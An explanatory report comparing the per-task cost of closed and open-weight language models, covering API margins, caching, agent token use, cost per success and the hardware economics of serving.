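# Cost per task of frontier and open-weight AI models once API margins are removed

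## What is being compared, and why list prices mislead

The cost per task of an AI model is the amount spent on one attempt at a piece of work, such as fixing a software bug or summarising a contract. The buyer's cost is the bill, the seller's cost is the computing that the attempt used, and the difference is the seller's margin. Most published comparisons use the bill. That does little harm when the sellers have similar margins, but it can mislead badly when one side of the comparison is a few companies with strong models and few rivals, and the other is dozens of firms selling nearly the same thing.

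The models compared here are large language models, which produce text and computer code one token at a time. A token is a short word or part of one. Business customers mostly reach a model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends a request over the internet, a reply comes back, and the seller charges for the tokens in both. The list price is the published rate per million tokens, before discounts. Output usually costs more than input. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) put the median ratio at 3 to 1 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of what firms pay for these models. Sellers charge much less for a cache read, which is input they have already processed, for instance because the customer sent the same long document a minute earlier.

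A closed model is one whose developer keeps the trained parameters private. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes them, so anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer need not release the training data or methods, and some licences restrict commercial use (Gillin, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, 2026). "Frontier model" here means one of the most capable models available at a given date, sold by a closed lab such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These labs sell families of models, from a flagship (the strongest one on general sale) down to small, cheap ones. Prices within a family can differ widely. In September 2026, a million output tokens cost $20 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.20 from GPT-5.6 Luna, according to a price table in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

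Gillin reports that open-weight models' share of traffic on Vercel's gateway, which passes developers' requests to many models, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026.

### Four ways to get a model's output

A buyer can use a closed lab's API, an open-weight model developer's API, a host (a company that runs and sells access to open-weight models made by others), or their own hardware.

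| Route | Who paid for training | Who pays for chips, power and idle hours | What the user pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lab's API | The lab | The lab | A price per token that the lab controls |
| Open-weight developer's API | The developer | The developer | A price per token, with hosts of the same model as rivals |
| Host | Someone else | The host | A price per token, under competition |
| Own hardware | Someone else | The user | Chips, bought or rented by the hour, and staff to run them |

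A closed lab may let cloud companies resell its models, as Anthropic does through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but buyers can save little by shopping around. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a given closed model hardly varied between sellers, while the price of a given open-weight model varied widely. Faster service explained some of that variation. Any firm with enough chips can download open weights and start selling, and by late 2025 at least ten providers were offering each of 14 open-weight models.

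The developer of an open-weight model competes with companies that sell the same model without having paid to create it. This limits how far the developer can raise its price above the cost of computing.

Users who run a model themselves stop paying a margin on tokens, though if they rent the chips, the cloud company earns a margin on the rental. They also take on the risk of idle machines, so their cost per token depends heavily on utilisation, the share of paid-for computing capacity that is doing useful work. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran an older open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, on two Nvidia H100 chips and changed only the number of requests arriving per second. The cost was $15.25 per million tokens at one request per second and $0.87 at 25. API customers don't face this variation, because the seller pools many customers' requests and bears the cost of any remaining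 idle time. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) points out that API customers also don't save money when a model runs faster, whereas users who rent hardware by the hour do.

Open models also take work to keep running. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models and 24% named maintenance and updates.

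### The price gap as it stands

Much of the evidence on prices comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers one interface to hundreds of models from many sellers. It forwards requests to those sellers rather than running the models itself, and it charges a fee, which Demirer and colleagues give as 5.5% on credit purchases.

The most recent measurement of the price gap between open-weight and closed models is The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a machine-run analysis of OpenRouter's public catalogue as of 6 November 2026. From the catalogue's 460 entries, the analysis dropped 90 that repeated another model under a free or batch-processing label, 4 with a price of zero, and 8 that pick a model afresh for each request and so have no fixed price. That left 358 models, 152 of them open-weight and 206 closed. With input and output prices blended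 three to one, the median closed model cost $1.975 per million tokens and the median open-weight model $0.352, a ratio of 5.6. Resampling the list 4,000 times, to see how much the ratio depends on which models are in it, gave a 95% interval of 3.75 to 9.05.

The same analysis found no trend since May 2023 that it could distinguish from noise, but the data are too scattered to rule out a fairly large one. They therefore don't support The Stochastic Parrot's conclusion that the gap "has simply never moved". The central estimate is that the gap narrows by about 17% a year, but the interval around it runs from widening by 29% a year to narrowing by almost half. Splitting the catalogue at its median release date instead suggests a widening gap, with a ratio of 4.8 among the older models and 5.9 among the newer ones.

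A bigger problem with using 5.6 as the answer is that every model counts once, whether millions of people use it or almost nobody does, and the figure isn't adjusted for how good the models are. Other researchers have tried to correct for either usage or quality.

Nagle and Yue (2025) used data on actual usage, also from OpenRouter, and found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. An MIT Sloan article about their work gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones from May to September 2025, a ratio of eight. Demirer and colleagues adjusted for quality by regressing the input price of 152 models on a composite benchmark score and other features, such as the length of text a model can take in. They found open-weight models 87% cheaper at the same score. That makes closed models between seven and eight times as expensive,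 so adjusting for quality did not shrink the gap.

The price gap is smaller when only the strongest open-weight models are counted. Tunguz (2026), an investor, compared such models with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in July 2026, using prices blended at nine parts input to one part output. The median model was only about 15% cheaper, although the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper. Mozilla likewise put the best open model of September 2026 three points behind the closed leader on a benchmark index, at 60% of its price. Part of the difference from the catalogue-wide figure comes from the blend, since Demirer and colleagues found that more capable models charge a higher premium for output, and a blend with little output gives that premium little weight. But most of the difference probably comes from which models are in the sample. The open-weight half of a catalogue includes many small models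 that wouldn't suit a buyer who needs something near the frontier.

Across the market, closed models list at roughly five to eight times the price of open-weight ones, but in some comparisons near the top of the market they list at well under twice the price.

### Taking the margin out

All of those figures are ratios of prices. To get from price to cost takes one definition and a line of algebra. Serving cost is what the seller spends on computing to answer requests, leaving out training and research. Margin is the share of the price that remains after serving cost:

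margin = (price − cost) / price

Rearranged, this gives:

cost = price × (1 − margin)

An estimate of serving cost obtained this way is a margin-free cost.

In an invented example, a closed model sells for $5 per million tokens at a margin of 80%, so it costs $5 × 0.2 = $1.00 to run. An open-weight model sells for $1 at a margin of 30%, so it costs $1 × 0.7 = $0.70. The closed model's price is 5 times as high, but its running cost is only about 1.4 times as high, so most of the price gap comes from the difference in margins.

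The result depends heavily on the margins that go in. This is the cost ratio for the same fivefold price gap under other assumptions, also invented:

| Closed seller's margin | Open seller's margin 0% | Open seller's margin 30% | Open seller's margin 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Removing margins narrows the price gap only when the closed model's seller has the higher margin. When both sellers have the same margin, as in the top right corner, the closed model still costs five times as much to run. Errors in high margins also affect the estimate of serving cost more. If the true margin is 75% and not 80%, the estimate rises by a quarter, whereas the same five-point error on a 30% margin changes it by only 7%. A lab's reported margin is normally an average over many products, so applying it to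 one model adds an error of unknown size.

There are good reasons to expect closed sellers to have higher margins. They face no rival selling the identical model, and their customers don't seem to respond much to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. However, Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets the labs' plain per-token pricing, with no subscription fee or volume discount, as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, which would suggest thinner margins on API sales. Theory doesn't settle the matter, so the size of the margin has to come from company accounts and estimates of computing costs.

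### What the buyer pays and what the task uses

Someone choosing a model for a product, or setting next year's budget, wants to know what they will pay. The seller's margin is irrelevant for that purpose, because a dollar of profit costs the buyer as much as a dollar of electricity. The buyer needs the cost per task or, better still, the cost per success, which is the cost per task divided by the share of attempts that succeed. The list price is a poor guide to either, since models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they fail. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026) tested a low-priced open-weight model whose replies were so long that each run cost more than a run of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

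Buyers may not pay the list price at all. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that its team used six subscriptions costing $1,200 a month in total, while a single 13-hour run through an API cost about $1,300. The team calculated that a month at that API rate would cost roughly $70,000, and doubts that subscription prices this low will last.

An economist would instead measure the resources a task uses, which excludes the margin because it is only a transfer from buyer to seller. Resource cost is the right measure for forecasting prices, since a seller with a wide margin can cut its price to match a cheaper rival, while one already selling near cost cannot. It is also the right measure for estimating how much work a given stock of chips can do, and for judging whether frontier capability is expensive to produce or just sold at a high margin. It also applies to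 a lab using its own models for its own research, since the lab pays itself no margin.

Such a lab does give up revenue, though, if customers would have paid to use the same chips. The opportunity cost of compute is what the chips would have earned in their best alternative use. When chips are scarce, this can be well above what the lab paid for them, in which case a margin-free cost understates the task's opportunity cost.

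Prices are easily mistaken for running costs. MIT Sloan's article says that closed models "cost 87% more to run", but the figures behind that claim are prices, $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. The percentage is also misapplied, since open models are 87% cheaper, which makes closed models about eight times as expensive.

### Why training cost stays out

Cost per task should include only what each additional task adds. It therefore includes the cost of serving the model but not the cost of training it, which is high but doesn't increase with the number of tasks.

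Training cost is also hard to spread over tasks, because that requires knowing how many tokens the model will process before its developer retires it, and outsiders almost never know. Training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, took about 3 million chip-hours, or $12 million at market rates, according to *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft. That comes to $0.12 per million tokens if the model processes 100 trillion tokens, but $12 per million, several times its list price, if it processes 1 trillion. The $12 million probably understates the cost of creating the model, because experiments and data generation can double the computing bill, according to the same draft. Closed frontier models have no published training costs.

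Company accounts can mix the two kinds of spending. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra. That spending includes computing that serves no customer, so the margin on serving alone should be higher than the 42% obtained by treating all of it as serving cost. Sacra warns that the ratio does not establish a gross margin.

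A margin-free cost excludes training, so it can't show whether one way of developing AI is cheaper overall than another. A closed lab also couldn't charge that little for long, because its margin pays for its research and its next model. A host of open-weight models can sell at close to serving cost indefinitely, but only as long as someone else keeps training good models and releasing them for free.

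## From the price of a token to the cost of a finished task

Price comparisons between models often assume about three input tokens for every output token, but agents use tokens very differently. An agent is a model running in a loop. It plans a step, runs a command, reads the result and repeats until it finishes the job or gives up. The model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the whole history each time, including the instructions, the files and the results of earlier commands. By the end of a long job, the software has sent the first file to the seller dozens of times.

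Input therefore accounts for most of a task's tokens and most of its cost. Solovey (2026), in *Cost Per Task, Not Cost Per Token*, cites an estimate that a 50-step coding session uses about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens, with input making up roughly 85% of the bill. Solovey, whose company sells tools for managing cloud bills, also summarises a preprint on coding agents that found up to thirty-fold differences in token use between runs. Any single figure for the cost of a task is therefore an average over runs that can vary widely.

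### What goes on the bill

The seller prices each call by counting a few kinds of token:

cost of one call = (new input × input price) + (cache reads × cache-read price) + (output × output price)

cost per task = the sum of this over every call in the attempt

New input is text that the seller has not recently processed. Cache reads are mostly the history that the agent's software keeps resending. Output costs more than input because the model generates it one token at a time. Output includes reasoning tokens, the intermediate working that many models write before they answer, and buyers pay the output price for these tokens even when the seller doesn't show them.

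Some sellers also charge for putting text into the cache. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a fee of 1.25 times the input price to keep text for five minutes, and twice the input price to keep it for an hour. The five-minute option starts saving money the first time the customer reuses the text, and the one-hour option the second time.

The formula also gives the seller's own cost if the price of each kind of token is replaced with the cost of serving it. Multiplying the whole bill by (1 − margin) gives the same answer only if that margin holds for this mix of tokens. A seller could easily have a higher or lower margin on cache reads than on output.

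### A reference task

The reference task uses 2 million input tokens, 90% of them cache reads, and 20,000 output tokens. An agent resends its history with each call, so if it adds the same amount of text at each of *n* calls, new text makes up 2/(*n* + 1) of its total input. With 19 calls, that is 10%, and the other 90% is read from cache. The reference task is therefore roughly an agent making 19 calls and adding about 10,500 tokens each time.

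At $4 per million input tokens, $20 per million output tokens, and cache reads at a tenth of the input price, the bill is:

- new input: 0.2 million × $4 = $0.80
- cache reads: 1.8 million × $0.40 = $0.72
- output: 0.02 million × $20 = $0.40
- total: $1.92

Here is the same task under other conditions:

| Case | New input | Cache reads | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | $0.80 | $0.72 | $0.40 | $1.92 |
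| No caching | $8.00 | none | $0.40 | $8.40 |
| Three times the output | $0.80 | $0.72 | $1.20 | $2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | $0.36 | $0.40 | $1.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with cache-write fees | $1.00 | $0.36 | $0.40 | $1.76 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | $0.28 | $0.47 | $0.09 | $0.84 |

Turning caching off more than quadruples the bill, while tripling the output adds only 42%. If the agent got 80% of its input from the cache instead of 90%, the reference case would cost $2.64, or 38% more.

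The cost of a job grows faster than the number of calls. If the agent needed 38 calls instead of 19, its output and new input would double, but its total input would rise from 2 million to 7.8 million tokens. The bill would rise from $1.92 to $5.36 with caching, and from $8.40 to $32 without it.

Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model with list prices of $4 and $20. It comes out below the reference case because Anthropic charges 5% of the input price for its cache reads, compared with 10% for most Claude models. The row with write fees is probably closer to a real bill, since an agent's software has to store new text in the cache before it can reuse it. Anthropic charges double for a faster version of Opus 5.5 and half for batch jobs that can wait. The batch discount suits single-call work, such as classifying a document, better than it suits an agent, which needs each answer before it can make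 the next call.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives the developer's own prices, which the table uses: $1.40 per million tokens for input, $4.40 for output and $0.26 for cache reads. Blended at three input tokens to one output token, Opus 5.5 costs 3.7 times as much as GLM-5.2. On the reference task it costs only 1.9 times as much, or 2.1 times with the write fees. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from cache reads, which are cheaper on Opus 5.5, at $0.20. GLM-5.2 would lose its price advantage if it needed about twice as many tokens to do the same task.

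*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that Opus 4.7 cost about $0.99 per million tokens in agentic use. The list prices were $5 for input and $25 for output, or $10 on average at three input tokens per output token. The estimate is lower because SemiAnalysis' own coding agents sent about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of their input came from the cache at $0.50 per million. With 91% of input cached, the calculation gives almost exactly $0.99. The estimate depends on one heavy user's habits, but the reference task gives nearly the same result, $0.95 per million.

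A low average price per token doesn't make the task cheap, because the average falls when the agent sends a huge number of cheap tokens on top of the expensive ones.

Caching helps much less in a short session with a lot of output. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.705. Reading 40,000 of the input tokens from the cache reduces that to $0.525, a saving of about a quarter. Caches also expire. If a user takes ten minutes to answer an agent's question, a five-minute cache lapses and the next call is billed at full price for the whole history. Solovey reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery cut its spending on models by 59% by raising its cache hit rate from 7% to 84%.

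### Hidden tokens and longer counts

Reasoning tokens make a bill hard to predict from the visible output. According to Solovey, a visible answer of 500 tokens can come with thousands of reasoning tokens. OpenAI doesn't show its models' reasoning tokens. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) points out that Anthropic stopped showing them by default with Opus 4.7 but still charges for them.

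Most sellers of reasoning models offer an effort setting that controls how much reasoning the model does. In *The open-weight discount just evaporated. Recheck your build-vs-buy math*, Ray and Scott report a test in which the programmer Simon Willison gave the same drawing prompt to two OpenAI models. The drawing cost 0.71 cents on the small GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning off and 48.55 cents on the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, a 68-fold difference. Willison changed both the model and the effort, although Ray and Scott attribute the difference to settings alone.

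Developers also count tokens differently, because each has its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kan and colleagues note that the tokenizer introduced with Opus 4.7 can produce up to 35% more tokens than its predecessor, which they treat as a 35% price rise. Solovey gives about 1.88 tokens per English word for Anthropic's recent models and about 1.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5. At those rates, a million input tokens is roughly 530,000 words for Anthropic and 850,000 for OpenAI, so the same price per token buys much less text from Anthropic. Measuring dollars per task avoids the problem because the total includes both the number of tokens and the price of each.

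### What tasks cost when someone measures them

The largest set of measured costs comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on hundreds of models. Its Intelligence Index combines nine sets of tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 includes 91 office tasks with up to 500 agent turns each, as well as coding and science tasks and 3,000 factual questions. The company applies list prices and a typical cache hit rate for each model to the token counts the seller reports, then averages the cost per task using the same weights as the index. The result is a cost per attempt that mixes long agent runs with questions that take one call.

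These are version 5 results for two open-weight models and one closed model at two effort settings. They come from Artificial Analysis' model pages *GPT-6 Astra*, *GLM-5.3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*, except the cost at low effort, which comes from another copy of the Astra page.

| Model and effort | Weights | List price, input / output | Score | Output tokens, whole index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
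| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | Closed | $10 / $50 | 57 | 54 million | $6.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | Closed | $10 / $50 | 43 | 10 million | $1.42 |
| GLM-5.3, maximum | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | 32 | 135 million | $5.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, maximum | Open | $0.15 / $0.50 | 28 | 124 million | $0.58 |

GPT-6 Astra's list price is 7 times GLM-5.3's for input tokens and 11 times for output tokens. But at low effort, it scored 11 points higher and cost less than a third as much per task, partly because it wrote about a thirteenth as many output tokens. The comparison is a little unfair to GLM-5.3, which would probably cost much less and score somewhat lower at a lower effort setting. Still, a buyer who wanted a score in the thirties and chose by list price could easily have picked the model that cost more per task.

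The open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash is cheaper than Astra per task, but by less than the gap in their list prices. Its list prices are between 1/100 and 1/67 of Astra's, but at maximum effort its cost per task is about 1/11 of Astra's. Flash processed 9.74 billion input tokens over the whole index, nearly six times Astra's 1.68 billion. It was also slower, taking 43 minutes per task, while Astra at low effort took 3 or 4.

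Higher effort settings bring diminishing returns. Moving Astra from high to maximum effort increased its output tokens from 26 million to 54 million but raised its score only from 55 to 57.

An older version of the index had easier tasks and much lower costs. In July 2026, Ray and Scott reported that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 51, at about $0.37 per task for GLM-5.2 and $0.21 for Luna. OpenAI has since cut Luna's price. Grok 4.5, a closed model from xAI, scored 54 at $0.31 per task. It cost more per output token than GLM-5.2 but used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2. The costs of stronger open-weight models compared better with those of the flagships. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at $0.94 per task, close to GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half the cost of Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80.

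A model with cheaper tokens can also cost more per task than another model from the same lab. Claude Sonnet 5 has a lower list price than Opus 4.8, but Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that it would cost more per task once its introductory discount ended. Solovey puts its cost per task after the discount at $2.29, compared with $1.80 for Opus 4.8. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output tokens per task than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

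These numbers are not comparable across versions of the index. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task on the older version. On version 5, the same model at the same effort setting scores 32 at $5.01 per task because the tasks are harder. The cost ranking can also change within one benchmark. Solovey followed two coding agents on another Artificial Analysis index. In May 2026, Anthropic's agent running Opus 4.7 cost $4.10 per task and OpenAI's running GPT-5.5 cost $4.82. By August, after price updates and new runs, Anthropic's agent cost $5.63 and OpenAI's cost $5.05.

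Cost also depends on the type of work. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Opus 4.8 across the whole index but more on the long office tasks, where it averaged nearly an hour per task (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

### Paying for the failures

Cost per success, the cost per task divided by the success rate, assumes that the buyer tries again until the model succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of earlier attempts. The buyer always pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the buyer starts again. So the expected number of attempts *N* satisfies *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. At $1.92 per attempt, the reference task costs $2.40 per success if 80% of attempts succeed and $3.84 if half do.

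Most buyers limit the number of retries. If attempts are independent, this doesn't raise the expected model cost per solved task, although Solovey says it does. With a 50% success rate and a limit of three attempts, a buyer makes 1.75 attempts per task on average and finishes 87.5% of tasks. That is two attempts per finished task, the same as without a limit. The limit only affects how many tasks stay unfinished.

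In July 2026, Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, and Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models, directly measured cost per success. They ran each of ten models six times on each of 40 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line jobs such as converting a file or debugging a program. The 2,400 runs cost $626 in API charges. Every model used the same simple agent, whose only tool ran commands. An attempt succeeded if it passed the task's test suite, which the agent couldn't see. Runs that exhausted their token budget or time counted as failures.

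| Model | Weights | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 33% | $0.018 | $0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Closed | 40% | $0.026 | $0.063 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 42% | $0.163 | $0.384 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 42% | $0.208 | $0.500 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 39% | $0.230 | $0.588 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67% | $0.424 | $0.636 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 66% | $0.441 | $0.670 |
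| GPT-5 | Closed | 41% | $0.317 | $0.769 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 49% | $0.494 | $1.014 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Closed | 23% | $0.288 | $1.233 |

The two strongest models, one closed and one open, cost almost the same per success, at $0.64 and $0.67. (Moonshot had promised but not yet released Kimi K3's weights.) OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was the cheapest. It passed only a third of its attempts but cost about a twelfth as much per success as GPT-5.5. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost only slightly more than gpt-oss-120b.

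The median cost per success was $0.50 for the five open models and $0.77 for the five closed ones, about 1.5 times as much, so Arize's conclusion that the open or closed label "predicts nothing that matters here" goes a bit too far. That ratio is still far below the fivefold or greater gap in list prices across the market, and ten models are too few to estimate it precisely.

The study has some limits. Fireworks earns money by hosting open-weight models, though the test suites leave little room for biased grading. Arize picked tasks that some models pass and others fail, so the pass rates would differ on ordinary work. Arize gives a margin of error of about six points for each pass rate, which is right for 240 independent attempts. But these were six attempts at each of 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to go the same way, so a different choice of tasks could have moved the results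 by more than six points.

### When the division misleads

The formula gives gpt-oss-120b a cost per success of $0.054, but a buyer can't count on saving over 90% by running it three times per task. That saving assumes a one-in-three chance on every task, whereas the model is good at some tasks and has little or no chance at others. It passed 65% of its attempts at easy tasks, 32% at medium ones and 14% at hard ones.

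An average pass rate of 14% can come from a few hard tasks that the model often solves and many that it never does, and retrying the latter adds cost without producing a result. If the model instead had a 14% chance of solving each hard task, the low pass rate would be acceptable. It would need about seven attempts per solved task, which cost about $0.13 at $0.018 each, while GPT-5.5, which passed 51% of its attempts at hard tasks, would need about $0.83 at its average cost per attempt.

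The data offer some evidence that gpt-oss-120b's successes bunch up in this way. Arize counted a task as reliably solved if a model passed at least four of its six attempts. If gpt-oss-120b had a one-in-three chance of passing each attempt on every task, it would have reliably solved about 4 of the 40 tasks. It solved 8, compared with 25 for GPT-5.5 and 26 for Kimi K3.

The formula uses one success rate for a whole set of tasks, so it can underestimate the cost of finishing them all. The expected number of attempts to finish a task is 1 divided by the success rate on *that* task, and the average of those numbers is always at least as high as 1 divided by the average success rate. If the success rate on even one task is zero, the expected cost of finishing the set by retrying is infinite. A report of cost per success should therefore also give the share of tasks that the model can do at all.

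A buyer can get around this by starting with a cheap model and moving to a stronger one after a failure. Arize simulated this using its recorded runs. A sequence of gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 solved about 32 of the 40 tasks at $0.525 per success, which was more tasks at a lower cost per success than GPT-5.5 alone. But working through all ten models one after another cost $1.319 per success, more than any single model, partly because no model solved about six of the tasks, and each of those cost the full price of ten attempts.

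Retrying and escalating both depend on knowing that an attempt has failed. Terminal-Bench has tests that detect failure, but much real work doesn't. Some failures are easy to spot, such as a program that won't run or an agent that repeats the same command until its budget runs out. In Arize's study, 91% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures were runs that hit the token limit. Other failures look like successes. For example, GPT-5.5 failed half of its attempts at a simple file conversion, and the agent reported no errors in those attempts.

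If a person has to check the result, their time belongs in the formula:

cost per success = (cost per task + cost of checking one attempt) / success rate

Including the cost of human review can reverse a ranking. For example, a closed model that costs $1.56 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.95 per success in computing alone, while an open-weight model that costs $0.84 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs $1.40 (the success rates are invented). Solovey cites a study in which senior engineers took 4.3 minutes on average to check each suggestion from an AI, which would cost about $5 at $70 an hour. Adding $5 to each attempt raises the cost per success to $8.20 for the closed model and $9.73 for the open one. At that hourly rate, the closed model is cheaper per success if reviewing each attempt takes longer than about 70 seconds.

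Some failures also do damage, for example when an agent refunds the wrong customer. Solovey adds a term for them:

total cost per correct result = cost per success + (chance that a bad result slips through × cost of putting it right)

He applies this to airline customer service, using a consultancy's test of two models and his own guesses about cost. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 64% of tasks and broke the airline's policy on 4%, while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 58% and broke policy on 9%. At assumed costs per attempt of $0.30 for Opus 4.8 and $0.22 for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 is cheaper per success, at $0.38 against $0.47. If each violation also costs $25 to fix, Opus 4.8 is cheaper, at $1.47 per correct task against $2.63. The $25 is a guess, but Opus 4.8 stays cheaper as long as fixing a violation costs more than about $1.80.

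## What it costs to run a model

Replacing the prices in those bills with costs requires an estimate of what a seller spends to process a million tokens. The seller pays for computing by the hour, either as rent or as the purchase price of chips spread over several years, and the chips turn out tokens at some rate. So:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the hardware / (millions of tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

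NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reports that its H200 GPU costs $1.41 an hour and produces 90 tokens per second, while its newer GB300 costs $2.65 an hour and produces 6,000 tokens per second.

| | H200 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly cost | $1.41 | $2.65 |
| Tokens per hour at full load | 0.324 million | 21.6 million |
| Cost per million tokens at full load | $4.35 | $0.12 |
| Cost per million tokens at 50% utilisation | $8.70 | $0.25 |

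NVIDIA chose this comparison to sell the newer chip. In August 2026, it claimed a smaller advantage for coding agents, with costs up to 10 times lower. Still, the hourly costs differ by a factor of two and the token rates by a factor of 65. Rents vary with chip supply, but most of the uncertainty about serving cost comes from the number of tokens per hour. That depends on the model, the length of the text, the speed each user gets and the quality of the software.

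### Why output costs more than input

To process a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) builds a theoretical model of serving cost from these two steps. The steps overlap, so the slower one determines how long processing takes.

Llama 3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters, which take up 70 billion bytes at one byte each. NVIDIA's H100 chip can read 3.3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, so reading the whole model takes about 21 milliseconds. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The chip can do 2,000 trillion operations per second at this precision, so the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds. If the chip reads the whole model to process a single token, it therefore spends about 300 times as long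 reading as calculating.

Processing the input, which engineers call prefill, avoids this problem. All the tokens of a prompt are available at once, so the chip can run thousands of them through the model for each read of the parameters. With a 2,000-token prompt, the arithmetic takes 140 milliseconds and reading the parameters still takes 21, so the chip calculates almost continuously.

The model produces output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it. In this stage, called decode, the chip reads all 70 billion bytes, produces one token and starts again. With a single user it could produce at most 47 tokens per second, so a million tokens would take 5.9 hours. At $2 an hour, the rent that Erdil assumes, those tokens would cost $11.80.

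### Sharing each read among many users

Sellers avoid most of that cost by batching, which means generating the next token for many users at the same time. One read of the parameters then yields one token for each user. The arithmetic takes as long as the reading when the batch reaches this size:

batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second / (2 × bytes read per second)

Serving about 300 users in one batch on an H100 cuts the cost of running Llama 3 70B 300-fold compared with serving one user at a time, to about $0.04 per million tokens. A larger batch makes every user wait longer without lowering the cost further, because the arithmetic then takes longer than reading the weights from memory.

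Real sellers don't reach $0.04, partly because many customers want more than 47 tokens per second. To go faster, a seller splits the model over several chips, each of which reads only its own part. The chips must then exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and they sit idle while they wait. With those delays included, Erdil estimates that the same model costs $0.37 per million tokens at 99 tokens per second, with seven chips and a batch of 109, or about nine times the ideal cost.

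Unused arithmetic capacity also explains much of the usual difference between input and output prices. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per parameter, Erdil estimates that chips use about 17% of their arithmetic capacity during decode, when they generate output, and probably 50% or more during prefill, when they process input. Input should therefore cost about a third as much as output, which is also the median ratio that Demirer and colleagues found in sellers' price lists.

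Batching only works with enough simultaneous requests, which is why an idle self-hosted machine is so expensive per token. Patil measured this directly and also cites an earlier test of medical models, in which the cost fell 2.6-fold as simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48.

Prefill and decode also interfere with each other when they share a chip. A long prompt makes every user in the batch wait while the chip processes it. Large sellers therefore run the two stages on separate groups of chips and adjust the proportions to the traffic, with more prefill chips for summarising long documents and more decode chips for agents that reuse most of their input from cache.

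### The price of speed

Running the same model on the same chips costs less per token when the seller uses larger batches, but each user gets text more slowly. In one test described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200, so each token used about 30 times as much chip time.

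Margins are hard to infer from prices because generating tokens faster can cost much more per token. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Opus 4.6, it offered roughly 2.5 times the speed for 6 to 12 times the price, and some users guessed that it ran on new hardware. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) showed that ordinary hardware could explain the price. On NVIDIA's B200 chips, the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 cost about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second and about $4 at 125, or about 7 times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. As they point out, R1 is not Opus, but its costs show that a much higher price for speed doesn't have to mean a high margin.

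Customers seem to want speed. To match the speeds at which hosts sold open-weight models in 2024, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to the customer rises with about the cube of its speed, so a token that arrives twice as fast is worth about eight times as much. Hosts therefore run models well above the cheapest speed, and any estimate of serving cost has to specify a speed.

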